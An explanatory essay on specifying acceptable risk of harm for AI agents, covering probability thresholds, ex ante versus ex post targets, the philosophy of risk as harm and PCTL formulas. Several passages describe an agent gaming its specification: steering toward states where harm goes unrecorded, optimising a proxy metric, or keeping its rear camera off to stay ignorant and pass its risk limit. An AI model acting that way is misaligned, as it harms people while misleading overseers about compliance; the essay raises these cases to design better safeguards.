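# Specifying acceptable risk of harm for AI agents with probabilistic logics and thresholds

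## What does it mean to set an acceptable risk for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. It may be a robot that carries parcels, a program that answers a company's mail and places its orders, or the controller of a power plant. A specification states precisely what the agent's behaviour must satisfy, and a specification of acceptable risk states how much risk of harm that behaviour may carry. The idea comes from older fields of engineering, where aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices go through strict safety certification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that developers in such industries must disclose every assumption behind the claim that a system meets society's risk thresholds, so that regulators can dispute those assumptions.

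Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the idea to AI by defining safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition includes the word "unacceptable" because, in Habli's view, avoiding harm completely is rarely feasible.

### Why a ban on all possible harm fails

Take a delivery robot that must bring a parcel across town. A short route leads through busy streets and a long one through quiet streets. On either route somebody may step out in front of the robot and get hurt. On the long route this is less likely, but the parcel arrives later. (The example adapts one from *One-Off Decisions*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, in which a robot is likelier to fall down the stairs on the short way than on the long one.)

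Suppose the designers' only safety rule is that the robot must take no action that could injure anyone. This excludes both the short route and the long one, since even quiet streets have some people on them. It also excludes crawling along with a flashing light, which still carries some probability of injury. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives a human example: if a person's right not to be killed extended to every act that raises the probability of death at all, nobody could drive a car in a town where other people live.

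The ban's wording determines what the robot may still do. If the ban covers only risks that the robot adds to the world, the robot can comply only by staying in its garage. If it covers any injury that the robot might have prevented, no behaviour complies, because the parcel may hold medicine and staying in the garage could also lead to harm. Under either wording, the ban forbids both the long route and the short one, so it gives no reason to prefer the long one. The designers therefore can't use the information they most need, which is that the long route is safer.

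Absolute bans can work for some events. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably admit nobody without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These forbidden events are narrow, and the machine's design largely determines whether they can happen, whereas an injury in the street also depends on the pedestrian. But the proof holds only for the machine as its designers described it. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware.

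*The Paralysis Argument* has nearly the same name but makes a different case. It starts from the unforeseeable long-term consequences of everyday actions and concludes that standard moral constraints on doing harm would, absurdly, require people to do as little as possible. The robot's problem arises even if we consider only the near-term risks of its actions. Moral philosophers have offered several replies to this problem, including a probability threshold, but they disagree about whether any such threshold is justified.

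### The general form of a limit

Engineers specify acceptable risk by limiting how likely harm may be, rather than requiring that it could never happen. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and it may be random, as when the robot tosses a coin to choose between the two routes. A *run* is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as one delivery by the robot. The *harm event* is the outcome that the specification counts as harm, and in any given run it either occurs or does not. The *horizon* is the length of time, or the number of steps, that the risk covers. Once the policy and the surroundings are fixed, every possible run has a probability, and the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs in which the harm event occurs. The *threshold*, written ε, is the highest probability of harm that the specification allows.

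A limit on risk then has this general form:

> The probability of event H, over horizon T, for population N, must be at most ε.

The population is the group of people whose harm counts. With ε = 0 the sentence is the absolute ban, and with ε = 1 it permits everything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk lists five meanings in wide technical use, including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. The general form limits only the probability, whereas a bound on expected harm also accounts for severity, so a broken leg counts for more than a bruise.

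A limit on the probability of harm works differently from the textbook method of choosing an action. In *One-Off Decisions*, every outcome has a utility, including accidents, and the robot takes the option with the highest expected utility. With the textbook's figures, the best plan is to wear protective pads and go the short way, because the time saved outweighs the greater chance of an accident. A threshold below the short way's accident probability would exclude that plan however much time it saved. Dalrymple and colleagues also prefer a bounded specification because an agent can satisfy it completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising, whereas an unbounded score always leaves more to gain.

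### What the form leaves open

Somebody has to decide what counts as H. For the robot, it might be any contact with a person, an injury that needs a doctor, or a death. Habli notes that safety engineers have traditionally started from damage to physical health, then added property and, more recently, psychological health and the environment. Some writers on AI would also include discrimination and misinformation. Designers often settle for a measurable stand-in, such as the force on the robot's bumper. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the stand-in.

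*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm as a yes-or-no variable, H, and leaves its definition open, but describes a problem with relying on a record of harm. If the record is false in some hard-to-reach states of the world, an agent can try to reach those states so that harm is recorded as not having occurred. H therefore has to represent the harm itself rather than the record of it.

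The next decision is which kind of probability counts. *Probability and Chance*, an encyclopedia article, opens with a weather report that gives a 90 percent chance of a hurricane. The *chance* of the hurricane is a fact about the atmosphere, while a listener's *credence* is how strongly they believe the hurricane is coming. If the meteorologists are mistaken, the chance may be very low even though they and their listeners are confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) adds a third kind, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim.

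The chance that the robot injures someone depends on brakes, streets and pedestrians, while its credence that it will do so depends on its data and training. A limit on the chance would protect people, but nobody can observe that chance directly. According to the encyclopedia's entry on risk, the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities are, strictly speaking, idealised ones with dice or coins. A limit on the robot's credence is much easier to check, but an overconfident robot will pass it even if the actual chance of injury is too high. Bengio and colleagues want the probability of harm under the true theory of the world to stay below the threshold. Because nobody knows the true theory, they look for an upper bound on that probability that a system could estimate from its data.

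The horizon may be one street crossing, one delivery or a year of service, and the same ε is far stricter over a year than over one crossing. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the horizon partly as a design choice. Operators can deploy a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A short horizon makes verification easier but leaves out any harm that takes longer to appear.

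Specifying N requires deciding who is in the group. Pedestrians surely are, but it is less clear whether the robot's owner is, since the owner profits from the deliveries and accepts their risks. It also matters whether ε applies to each person separately or to the group as a whole, because the probability that somebody gets hurt can be much higher than the probability for any one person. Habli holds that anyone judging whether a risk is acceptable must ask "to whom" and "given what else", and must involve the people affected or representatives they trust.

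An engineer can calculate whether a policy meets a threshold ε of one in a million, but the calculation doesn't show that one in a million is the right threshold. Habli calls acceptability a social notion rather than a technical one, and Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally settle the criteria.

On the ex ante reading of a risk limit, an agent violates the limit by choosing an action or policy whose risk exceeds ε, whether or not anyone is harmed. On the ex post reading, whether the agent violated the limit depends on the harm that occurred. Which reading a specification should target is disputed.

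### World model, specification and verifier

A limit on the probability of harm is of little use without a way to estimate that probability and check that the agent stays within the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three necessary parts under the name "guaranteed safe AI". The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect the world. For the robot, it would cover streets, braking distances and the behaviour of pedestrians. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the agent satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

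The world model is necessary because harm depends on what the agent's actions cause. Without one, a verifier can only check how the agent's outputs relate to its inputs. For instance, it can check that the robot always brakes when its camera shows an obstacle, but not whether the robot hits anyone.

In the paper's formal definition, a policy π takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns one or more probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification ψ gives every pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the limit is a "permissible set" that the result must lie in for the system to qualify.

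If ψ(π, m) is the probability of the harm event within the horizon, the permissible set is the interval from 0 to ε. The verifier may return a range rather than a single number, in which case the whole range must lie within the permissible set. If ε is 0.01, a range from 0.002 to 0.008 passes, but a range from 0.002 to 0.03 fails, even though the true probability may be as low as 0.002. Designers can also write the threshold into the specification, as in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). ψ is then 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it does not, and only 1 is permissible.

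The world model may return several distributions because some probabilities are unknown, such as how likely a particular pedestrian is to step off the kerb. The model can then contain a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the limit holds for each one. This guards against a wrong guess, but if the set includes pedestrians who throw themselves under the wheels, no route can pass and the agent is again paralysed.

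Bengio and colleagues apply the same scheme to single actions. In the simplest case the agent works in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action. For a state s and a candidate action a, the probability of harm is

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(harm | s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each next state contributes its own probability times the probability that it is harmful. The theory that supplies these probabilities may be wrong, so the check uses a cautious upper bound on the result, and a guardrail rejects the action if that bound is too high.

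The value of a guarantee depends on the quality of its world model, specification and verifier, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade all three. World models range from none, through a trained black-box simulator, to models that mathematicians have verified as sound abstractions of physical law. Specifications are graded from 0 to 7, and a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is at level 2. A developer's instruction in a chatbot's prompt, such as "do not harm anyone", belongs at roughly that level. Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is the kind of result a threshold requires, is at level 9.

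Even a level 9 bound is relative to the model. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy satisfies its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. According to the paper, the policy will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in ten thousand and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 0.905. So even if the proof shows zero risk in the model, the real-world risk of violating the specification could be as high as about 9.5 percent, and the proof could not on its own support a threshold of 1 percent. Supporting that threshold over 1,000 steps would require a δ of about one in a hundred thousand.

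A world model that predicts well on average can still lead an agent to cause harm. For example, a model of street traffic can predict nearly every crossing correctly but miss the one where a child runs after a ball. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

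One objection is that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. This shows that other methods share the weakness, but not that anyone can build a model accurate enough for a given ε. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. They may be right, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no human could audit, and they acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may have to be traded off in modelling human behaviour.

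The scheme is getting a practical trial of sorts in Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme based on it. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists £59 million in funding and a somewhat different aim. The programme is to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls, because, according to the page, AI agents already write software far faster than anyone can verify it.

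## Should a specification forbid causing harm or imposing risk?

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a busy junction at full speed with worn brakes and happens to hit nobody. Another keeps to quiet streets at walking pace, well inside its risk limit, but a man trips off the kerb and breaks his wrist on its bumper. The slow robot violates a specification that forbids causing harm but complies with one that forbids imposing too much risk, and the fast robot does the opposite.

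The ex post target is a condition on a finished run. If ω is the run and H is the set of runs in which the harm event occurs, the condition is

ω ∉ H.

To check it, an inspector needs an accurate record of the run, but doesn't need to know what the robot believed or what else could have happened. The ex ante target is a condition on a choice, given the information available when the agent made it. If I is that information and a is the action, the condition is

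P(H | I, a) ≤ ε.

This formula does not include the actual outcome. Two robots that have the same information and choose the same action therefore either both comply with the limit or both violate it, even if only one of them injures somebody.

If a careful choice is one whose risk is at most ε, and a reckless choice is one whose risk is higher, the verdicts are these:

| | No harm occurs | Harm occurs |
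|---|---|---|
| **Careful choice** | Complies with both targets | Complies ex ante, violates ex post |
| **Reckless choice** | Violates ex ante, complies ex post | Violates both targets |

A robot can very often meet one target while missing the other. Suppose the risk limit ε is 0.01 per trip, and a careful robot runs a risk of 0.001 while a reckless one runs a risk of 0.1. Over 1,000 trips each, the careful robot will harm somebody about once and the reckless robot about 100 times. On the other 900 or so trips, the reckless robot meets the ex post target despite exceeding the risk limit. A short run of harmless trips is weak evidence that a robot's risk is low, since a robot with a 10 percent risk per trip completes 20 trips without harm about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

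### The case for limiting risk

Sven Ove Hansson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes a bridge that has to carry a single, very heavy transport and has a 50 percent risk of collapsing unless it is reinforced. The people in charge decide not to reinforce it, and the transport crosses safely. On the view Hansson calls actualist, a risky choice is as good as its actual outcome, so the decision was right. Most people would call the decision wrong, even before knowing the outcome.

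The actualist view also doesn't help the engineers decide, because they don't yet know whether the bridge will hold. The philosopher Holly Smith points out that agents often lack the information to apply standards of objective rightness directly. Because agents still need guidance, she holds that an action must also have a subjective moral status.

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, gives an even simpler case. Shooter enters the room of her sleeping housemate, Target, points a revolver at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun does not fire, and Shooter never plays again. If Target found out, she might live in fear, buy a lock or move house, and these would all be harms, so suppose she never finds out. Shooter has then imposed a *pure risk*, which never turns into harm and which the exposed person never learns of. Her act would satisfy a specification that counts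 only injuries, but Bowen takes it as common ground that what she did matters morally.

Designers have a practical reason to agree. Shooter quits the game after one round, but an AI agent normally keeps following the same policy. If every run that happens to cause no harm satisfies the specification, nobody has grounds to change the policy until someone gets hurt.

### The case for judging by the harm

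People care about risk because they care about harm. If a supposedly risky way of driving never injured anyone, there would be no reason to limit it. An ex post target addresses the harm directly, and an inspector can usually observe whether that harm occurred.

A rule against causing harm also needs no agreed probability, because the man's wrist is broken whatever the chance of injury was. The chance that the slow robot would injure somebody on its trip could be estimated by counting injuries per trip for all delivery robots, for that model, for wet evenings, or for streets near a school. Each count gives a different number, and each is correct as a frequency. The manufacturer and the injured man would probably pick different ones.

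Negligence law in Britain and the United States largely works this way. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) describes the case of Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose employer, a railway company, negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. If he had developed cancer, he would have been entitled to compensation. He had no symptoms, and the US Supreme Court rejected his claims for the fear of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring. A US appeals court has likewise held that speeding is wrongful but is not a tort (a wrong for which one can sue) unless it injures someone.

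Adar and Perry criticise the rule. Negligence law already recognises a duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk, and they find it incoherent that a breach of this duty has no remedy until harm follows. They also think the rule is unfair to the exposed person, and inefficient, since Buckley could not even have obtained a court order to stop the exposure. The asbestos he was exposed to can cause cancer decades later, and until then an inspector who looked only for illness would find that the employer had complied.

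### Is a risk already a harm?

The two targets would give the same result for Shooter if being at risk were itself a harm. H would then occur in any run where the agent exposes somebody to a serious risk, so a reckless agent could no longer comply through luck.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that an unwanted risk harms people even if nothing comes of it. As Rowe reports her argument in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and thwarting a preference makes a person worse off. John Oberdiek reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to autonomy. To lead a life of their own, people need enough safe options to choose from, and a risk can make an option unsafe. He compares it to a trap on a path. Someone who happens to walk another way never touches the trap, but has still lost the option of using the path safely. Placani, in *When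 the Risk of Harm Harms*, makes the narrower claim that intentionally imposing a risk on people without their consent can set back their interest in being treated with dignity.

Rowe replies that a risk cannot interfere with anybody's interests. Suppose Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and doesn't notice. She believes that it holds one live round, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. Her credence that she will kill him is one in six, yet the gun cannot shoot him. The risk exists only in her mind and does nothing to Adam. Rowe then considers risk as an objective fact. He imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a loaded gun that fires at Adam if number 13 comes up. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and the matter is settled once a ball is out, so the harm of being at risk could only begin while the balls are tumbling. But a perfect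 predictor might already know then that number 13 will not come up, and a guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off.

In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson answers by changing the account of objective chance. He defines the chance of an event as the credence of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as anyone could. This number depends on facts outside anybody's mind, as the temperature does, and a dangerous temperature can set back a runner's interest in safety even if she doesn't know what it is. On this account, Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, if doing so creates a real chance of his death. If a perfect predictor can rule out number 13, the chance was zero and Adam was never at risk.

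This answers Rowe's objection, but it makes pure risk much rarer. Once the cylinder of Shooter's revolver has stopped, an ideal reasoner would presumably know that the chamber under the hammer is empty. Shooter would then have imposed no risk on Target, so the case that made pure risk seem wrong would no longer be an example of it.

Bowen raises several objections to the view. Against the argument from preferences, he imagines Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan stays at home, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, Target wants not to be at risk because she doesn't want a bullet to hit her, and no bullet does. Some people may dislike risk for its own sake, but Shooter's act would matter even if Target were not one of them. Against the argument from autonomy, Bowen points out that Target is asleep and not choosing anything, and that playing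 roulette against a baby would be no better, even though a baby has no autonomy to lose. The comparison with a trap also leaves it unclear how to grade risks. A trap that works one time in two and a trap that works one time in 200 both make the path unsafe, but setting the first is surely worse.

Bowen's last objection concerns how to add the harm of a risk to the harm that results. Suppose one person faces a 0.5 risk of an electric shock and another a 0.25 risk of the same shock, and both receive it. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm and each risk counts as its expected harm, the first person has suffered 150 units and the second 125, although their injuries are identical. Finkelstein proposes that the actual harm absorbs the harm of the risk, so that both totals are 100. Bowen replies that the shock would then have made the first person worse off by only 50 units and the second by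 75, because they had already suffered 50 and 25 from the risk. There seems to be no reason why the same shock should do less damage to the person who was more likely to receive it.

The preference view still has defenders. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) argues that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm, and defends this claim against what he regards as the strongest objection. Some of the dispute is about what "harm" means. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm*, measures harm by whether a person is worse off than before. Bowen measures it by whether the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been, while Rowe and Stefánsson speak of setbacks to legitimate interests. But a different baseline does not by itself answer the point about Dan, which concerns the kinds of desire that contribute to well-being.

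Each position implies a different definition of H. If Finkelstein or Zhou is right, H should include exposure to an unwanted risk. Inspectors would then need a probability to decide whether H had occurred, and the ex post target would lose one of its main advantages. They would also need to know whether the exposed person minded. If Oberdiek is right, H should include the removal of safe options, a definition that fits pedestrians planning their way home better than sleepers and infants. If Rowe or Bowen is right, H should contain only outcomes such as injuries, and a limit on risk has to be a separate condition on the agent's choices.

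The separate condition looks like the better design even for people who think risk is a harm. It avoids scoring one electric shock as 150 and another as 125, and it still rules out Shooter's game. Designers also don't have to settle whether risk is a harm first, because Rowe and Bowen both accept that imposing a risk can be wrong without being a harm. Bowen suggests that it may be wrong because of what the evidence supported at the time, or because people have a right that others could not *easily* have harmed them. Rowe thinks imposing a risk is less objectionable if the risk is not a harm, which might affect how strict ε should be but doesn't remove the need for a limit. Once people learn of a risk, their fear and the cost of their precautions can be harms on any of these views, so designers can include them in H.

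### How a penalty for harm becomes a limit on risk

Designers might instead keep the ex post target and attach a penalty L to the harm event. If b(a) is the benefit of an action, an agent that plans by expected penalty picks the action with the highest value of

b(a) − L · P(H | I, a).

When the agent plans, the harm has not yet occurred, so the agent can respond only to its probability. The penalty applies after harm occurs, but the agent uses it beforehand to evaluate its options.

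Suppose the short route carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury and the long route a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the penalty for an injury is £100,000. The expected penalty is £10 on the short route and £1 on the long one. If the short route saves £2 worth of time, the robot takes the long one. If the long route would make a parcel late and cost £50, the robot takes the short one. A large enough benefit can outweigh any risk, as it can when maximising expected utility. A threshold of 1 in 50,000 would prevent this by ruling out the short route regardless of the benefit.

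One could also charge for the risk itself. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend David McCarthy's theory that compensation and liability reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for imposing risks on others. For a robot that plans by expected cost, a £10 charge on every short trip is equivalent to a £100,000 penalty after one trip in 10,000.

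In practice they can give different results. If the robot's owner has only £5,000, the owner can lose no more than that after an injury, so the expected penalty for the short route falls from £10 to 50 pence. The effect of a penalty also depends on the agent's own estimate of the risk. A robot that wrongly puts the chance of injury at one in a million will expect to pay 10 pence. Adar and Perry make a related complaint about negligence law, that making some people pay after an injury is an indirect way of getting others to take care.

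A specification with an ex ante target still needs a record of what happened. Estimates of risk come from past runs labeled to show whether harm occurred. Without injury reports, the robot would have little evidence that wet cobbles are dangerous. Auditors need the same record to test the robot's estimates. If the robot assigned a 0.001 probability of injury to each of 10,000 crossings, auditors should expect about 10 injuries. If they find 60, the estimates are almost certainly too low.

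Liability and compensation also depend on the outcome. The man with the broken wrist has medical bills even though the slow robot complied with its limit. The robot's choice was acceptable ex ante, but that doesn't settle who should pay them. Rowe notes a common belief that a wrong requires compensation only if it also harmed the victim. On that view, Target would have no claim against Shooter unless the risk itself had harmed her.

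### The agent that does not look

An ex ante limit on risk has to rely on somebody's credence, because nobody can observe the chance of harm directly. If it relies on the agent's own credence, the agent may be able to comply by staying ignorant.

Suppose a robot has to reverse out of a loading bay and would certainly injure anyone behind it. It has learned from long experience that someone is there one time in 200. Its specification forbids reversing if it estimates the probability of injury at more than 1 percent. If the robot doesn't look, its estimate is 0.5 percent and it may reverse. If it turns on its rear camera and sees someone, its estimate rises to nearly 100 percent and it has to wait. A robot that maximizes delivery speed within this limit will therefore leave the camera off. Over 1,000 reversals, it will injure about five people while complying with the limit every time.

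The robot's credence is well calibrated, and looking would not change it on average. Out of 1,000 looks, about five would raise it to 100 percent and 995 would lower it to zero, for an average of 0.5 percent. By not looking, the robot avoids having to stop on those five occasions. If somebody were there 3 percent of the time, the robot could not reverse without looking, and the same threshold would give it a reason to use the camera.

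Operations researchers met this problem half a century ago in optimisation problems with a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a bad event. Free information should never make a planner worse off on average, because the planner can ignore it. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave a chance-constrained example in which information had a negative expected value and perfect information was worse than partial information. Charnes and Cooper (1975) published a comment on this supposed dilemma, and Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, later used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within such models.

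In the loading bay, the robot can lose by turning on the camera because the limit applies again after it has looked. Applying the limit only once, to the whole policy before the robot looks, would remove that disadvantage, but it would also allow the robot to look and then reverse whatever the camera shows. The overall risk of that policy is still 0.5 percent, so it passes, although five times in 1,000 the robot would knowingly run somebody over. The limit therefore has to apply to what the robot knows when it acts, and something other than the limit has to make it look.

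One fix is to add a duty to investigate. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives nearly the same example with a human driver, who should check that nobody is behind the car before backing up to park. She cites the philosopher Gideon Rosen's term for such duties, "procedural epistemic obligations", and derives them from other duties, such as the duty not to harm people. Ignorance is often an excuse, but most philosophers think it does not excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, John presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls. Whether he is to blame for her fall depends partly on whether he is to blame for not knowing what the switch did.

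It is hard to specify how much an agent should investigate before acting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems to be poor advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, discusses the difficulty for duty-based theories on which duties depend on what the agent believes. According to Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, Smith contends that these theories cannot correctly determine whether an agent ought to gather more information before acting. Lee-Stronach replies that they can use decision theory to measure how much the information matters morally. In the loading bay, looking and then waiting if necessary prevents an injury with probability 0.005. If an injury is valued at £100,000, a look is worth £500 and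 takes the robot a second or two.

This calculation still uses the robot's own credence, so a robot that is certain the bay is empty will assign no value to looking. The other repair, a standard of reasonable belief, replaces that credence with the probability a reasonable person would assign given the evidence. Oberdiek measures risk in roughly this way, and adds that the description of the risk must be justifiable to the person who bears it as well as the person who imposes it, so that the imposer can't play it down. But if the only evidence that counts is what the robot already has, the robot with its camera off still meets this standard, because 0.5 percent is a reasonable estimate for someone who hasn't looked.

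The two repairs work better together. Let I⁺ be everything that the agent knows plus whatever it would have learned from the required checks, and let P* be the probability that a competent assessor would assign on that evidence. The condition becomes

P*(H | I⁺, a) ≤ ε.

The assessor must take account of everything the agent knows, including what no human could have noticed. Otherwise, the specification would allow a robot to ignore a child whom only its radar had detected. Designers can also define the checks a machine must make much more precisely than a general duty to be reasonable does. For example, they can require a camera image less than half a second old that covers three metres behind the robot, and an inspector can check the log to see whether the robot took one.

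A precise list will still omit dangers that nobody thought of, and it cannot show that the robot meant no harm. Hansson compares throwing a brick from a high building onto a person with throwing one without checking that nobody is below. He doubts that calculating probabilities can express the moral difference between the two acts.

The duty to look must also apply to the designers. A robot without a rear camera cannot see behind itself. If the specification only requires the robot to use the sensors it has, the manufacturer can meet the limit more cheaply by leaving the camera out.

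## How does a probabilistic temporal logic state a limit on risk?

A computer can check a limit on risk only if designers write it in a language with precisely defined meanings. One such language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. They developed it to state requirements for real-time systems, for instance that a system must answer a request within two seconds with a probability of at least 98 percent.

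PCTL extends an older language, computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas describe what happens on every possible run or on at least one. CTL can express an absolute ban, that no run ever reaches harm, but not how likely harm is. PCTL adds probabilities and time limits.

### The parts of a formula

PCTL formulas describe a Markov chain, a model that moves between states in steps, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A delivery robot that follows a fixed policy can form such a chain together with its surroundings. In each state, labels such as "harm" or "delivered" are either true or false.

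Some formulas are true or false of a state (written Φ) and others are true or false of a run (written ψ). The grammar for building them is short:

> Φ ::= true | p | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈q[ψ]
>
> ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤T Φ

Here p is any label, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The sign ⋈ stands for ≤, <, ≥ or >, and q is a number from 0 to 1. The letters X and U are the temporal operators "next" and "until". Designers usually add the abbreviations F for "eventually" and G for "always".

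| Run formula | True of a run if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X Φ | Φ is true after one step | X conflict |
| Φ₁ U≤T Φ₂ | Φ₂ becomes true within T steps, and Φ₁ is true at every step until then | ¬harm U≤100 delivered |
| F≤T Φ | Φ is true at some point within T steps | F≤100 harm |
| G≤T Φ | Φ is true at every point up to step T | G≤100 ¬harm |

The probability operator P turns a formula about runs into a formula about a state. The formula P≤ε[F≤T harm] is true at a state if the runs from that state that reach harm within T steps have a total probability of at most ε. This is the general form of a limit on risk, with the label "harm" as H, T as the horizon and ε as the threshold. PCTL has no separate parameter for the population N, so designers have to build it into the label by deciding whose injuries make "harm" true.

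P≥0.99[G≤T ¬harm] sets the same limit as P≤0.01[F≤T harm], because a run avoids harm for T steps exactly when it doesn't reach harm within T steps. A delivery robot that never leaves its garage satisfies both formulas. Designers can rule this out with the until operator. P≥0.99[¬harm U≤100 delivered] is true only if, with probability at least 0.99, the robot delivers the parcel within 100 steps and hurts nobody on the way. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use a formula of this "reach-avoid" kind as their safety specification in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The disadvantage of such a formula is that it counts a late parcel and an injured pedestrian equally as failures.

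### A limit worked out by hand

Suppose the robot's state is clear, conflict or harm, where conflict means somebody is in its path. From clear, it stays clear with probability 0.99 and enters conflict with probability 0.01. From conflict, it returns to clear with probability 0.98 and reaches harm with probability 0.02. A run that reaches harm stays there.

Let c(k) be the probability of reaching harm within k steps from clear, and r(k) the same probability from conflict. With no steps left, both are 0. With k steps left, the robot takes one step and then has k − 1 steps left in its new state, so

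c(k) = 0.99 · c(k − 1) + 0.01 · r(k − 1)

r(k) = 0.98 · c(k − 1) + 0.02.

The last term is 0.02 times 1, because a robot in the harm state has already reached harm. Applying the two equations three times gives:

| Steps left | From clear | From conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.000398 | 0.020196 |

The last figure for clear is the sum of the probabilities of the only two routes from clear to harm within three steps. The robot can enter conflict at once and then cause harm (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002), or stay clear for one step first (0.99 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000198). The formula P≤0.01[F≤3 harm] is therefore true at clear and false at conflict.

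Without a horizon, the same probabilities appear on both sides of each equation, so c = 0.99c + 0.01r and r = 0.98c + 0.02. The first equation gives c = r, and the second then gives c = 1. The robot is certain to injure somebody eventually, although it takes 5,050 steps on average. The probability of an injury is about 2 percent within 100 steps, 18 percent within 1,000 and 86 percent within 10,000. A limit of 1 percent holds for horizons of up to 51 steps and fails for every longer one.

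Slowing the robot down would change these figures but not the long-run result, as long as some risk remains at every stage. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit with an infinite horizon is then almost as strict as an absolute ban. They suggest basing the horizon on the mission's length, the battery's life or the time a safety procedure needs.

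If the model includes an end to the task, the horizon can be the whole task instead of a number of steps. Suppose that at each step from clear, the robot finishes its delivery with probability 0.01, enters conflict with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays clear. A finished robot can do no more harm, so the probability that it ever injures anyone falls from 1 to about 0.02. The limit then applies to each delivery separately.

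### Treating a risky state as the violation

The formulas so far are flat, in that they contain one P operator and bound the probability of actual harm. Since P[…] is itself a formula about states, it can also go inside another P operator. An example is

P≥0.99[G≤T P≤0.01[F≤3 harm]].

The inner formula is true in states where the risk of harm over the next three steps is at most 0.01. The whole formula requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot stays in such states for T steps. In the example, the clear state meets the inner limit, but the conflict state breaks it because its risk is 0.020196. A run violates the inner limit as soon as the robot enters the conflict state, even if the person steps aside and nobody gets hurt.

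This is a formal version of the ex ante target. Both the flat and the nested formula limit a probability in advance, but the probabilities are of different events. Starting from clear, the robot has a 0.18 percent probability of reaching harm within ten steps and a 9.6 percent probability of entering conflict. In almost all of the runs that break the inner limit, no harm occurs. Shooter's game of Russian roulette also violates the inner limit, whether or not the gun fires, if the model includes a state in which she is about to pull the trigger. With one round in six chambers, the risk in that state is about 17 percent.

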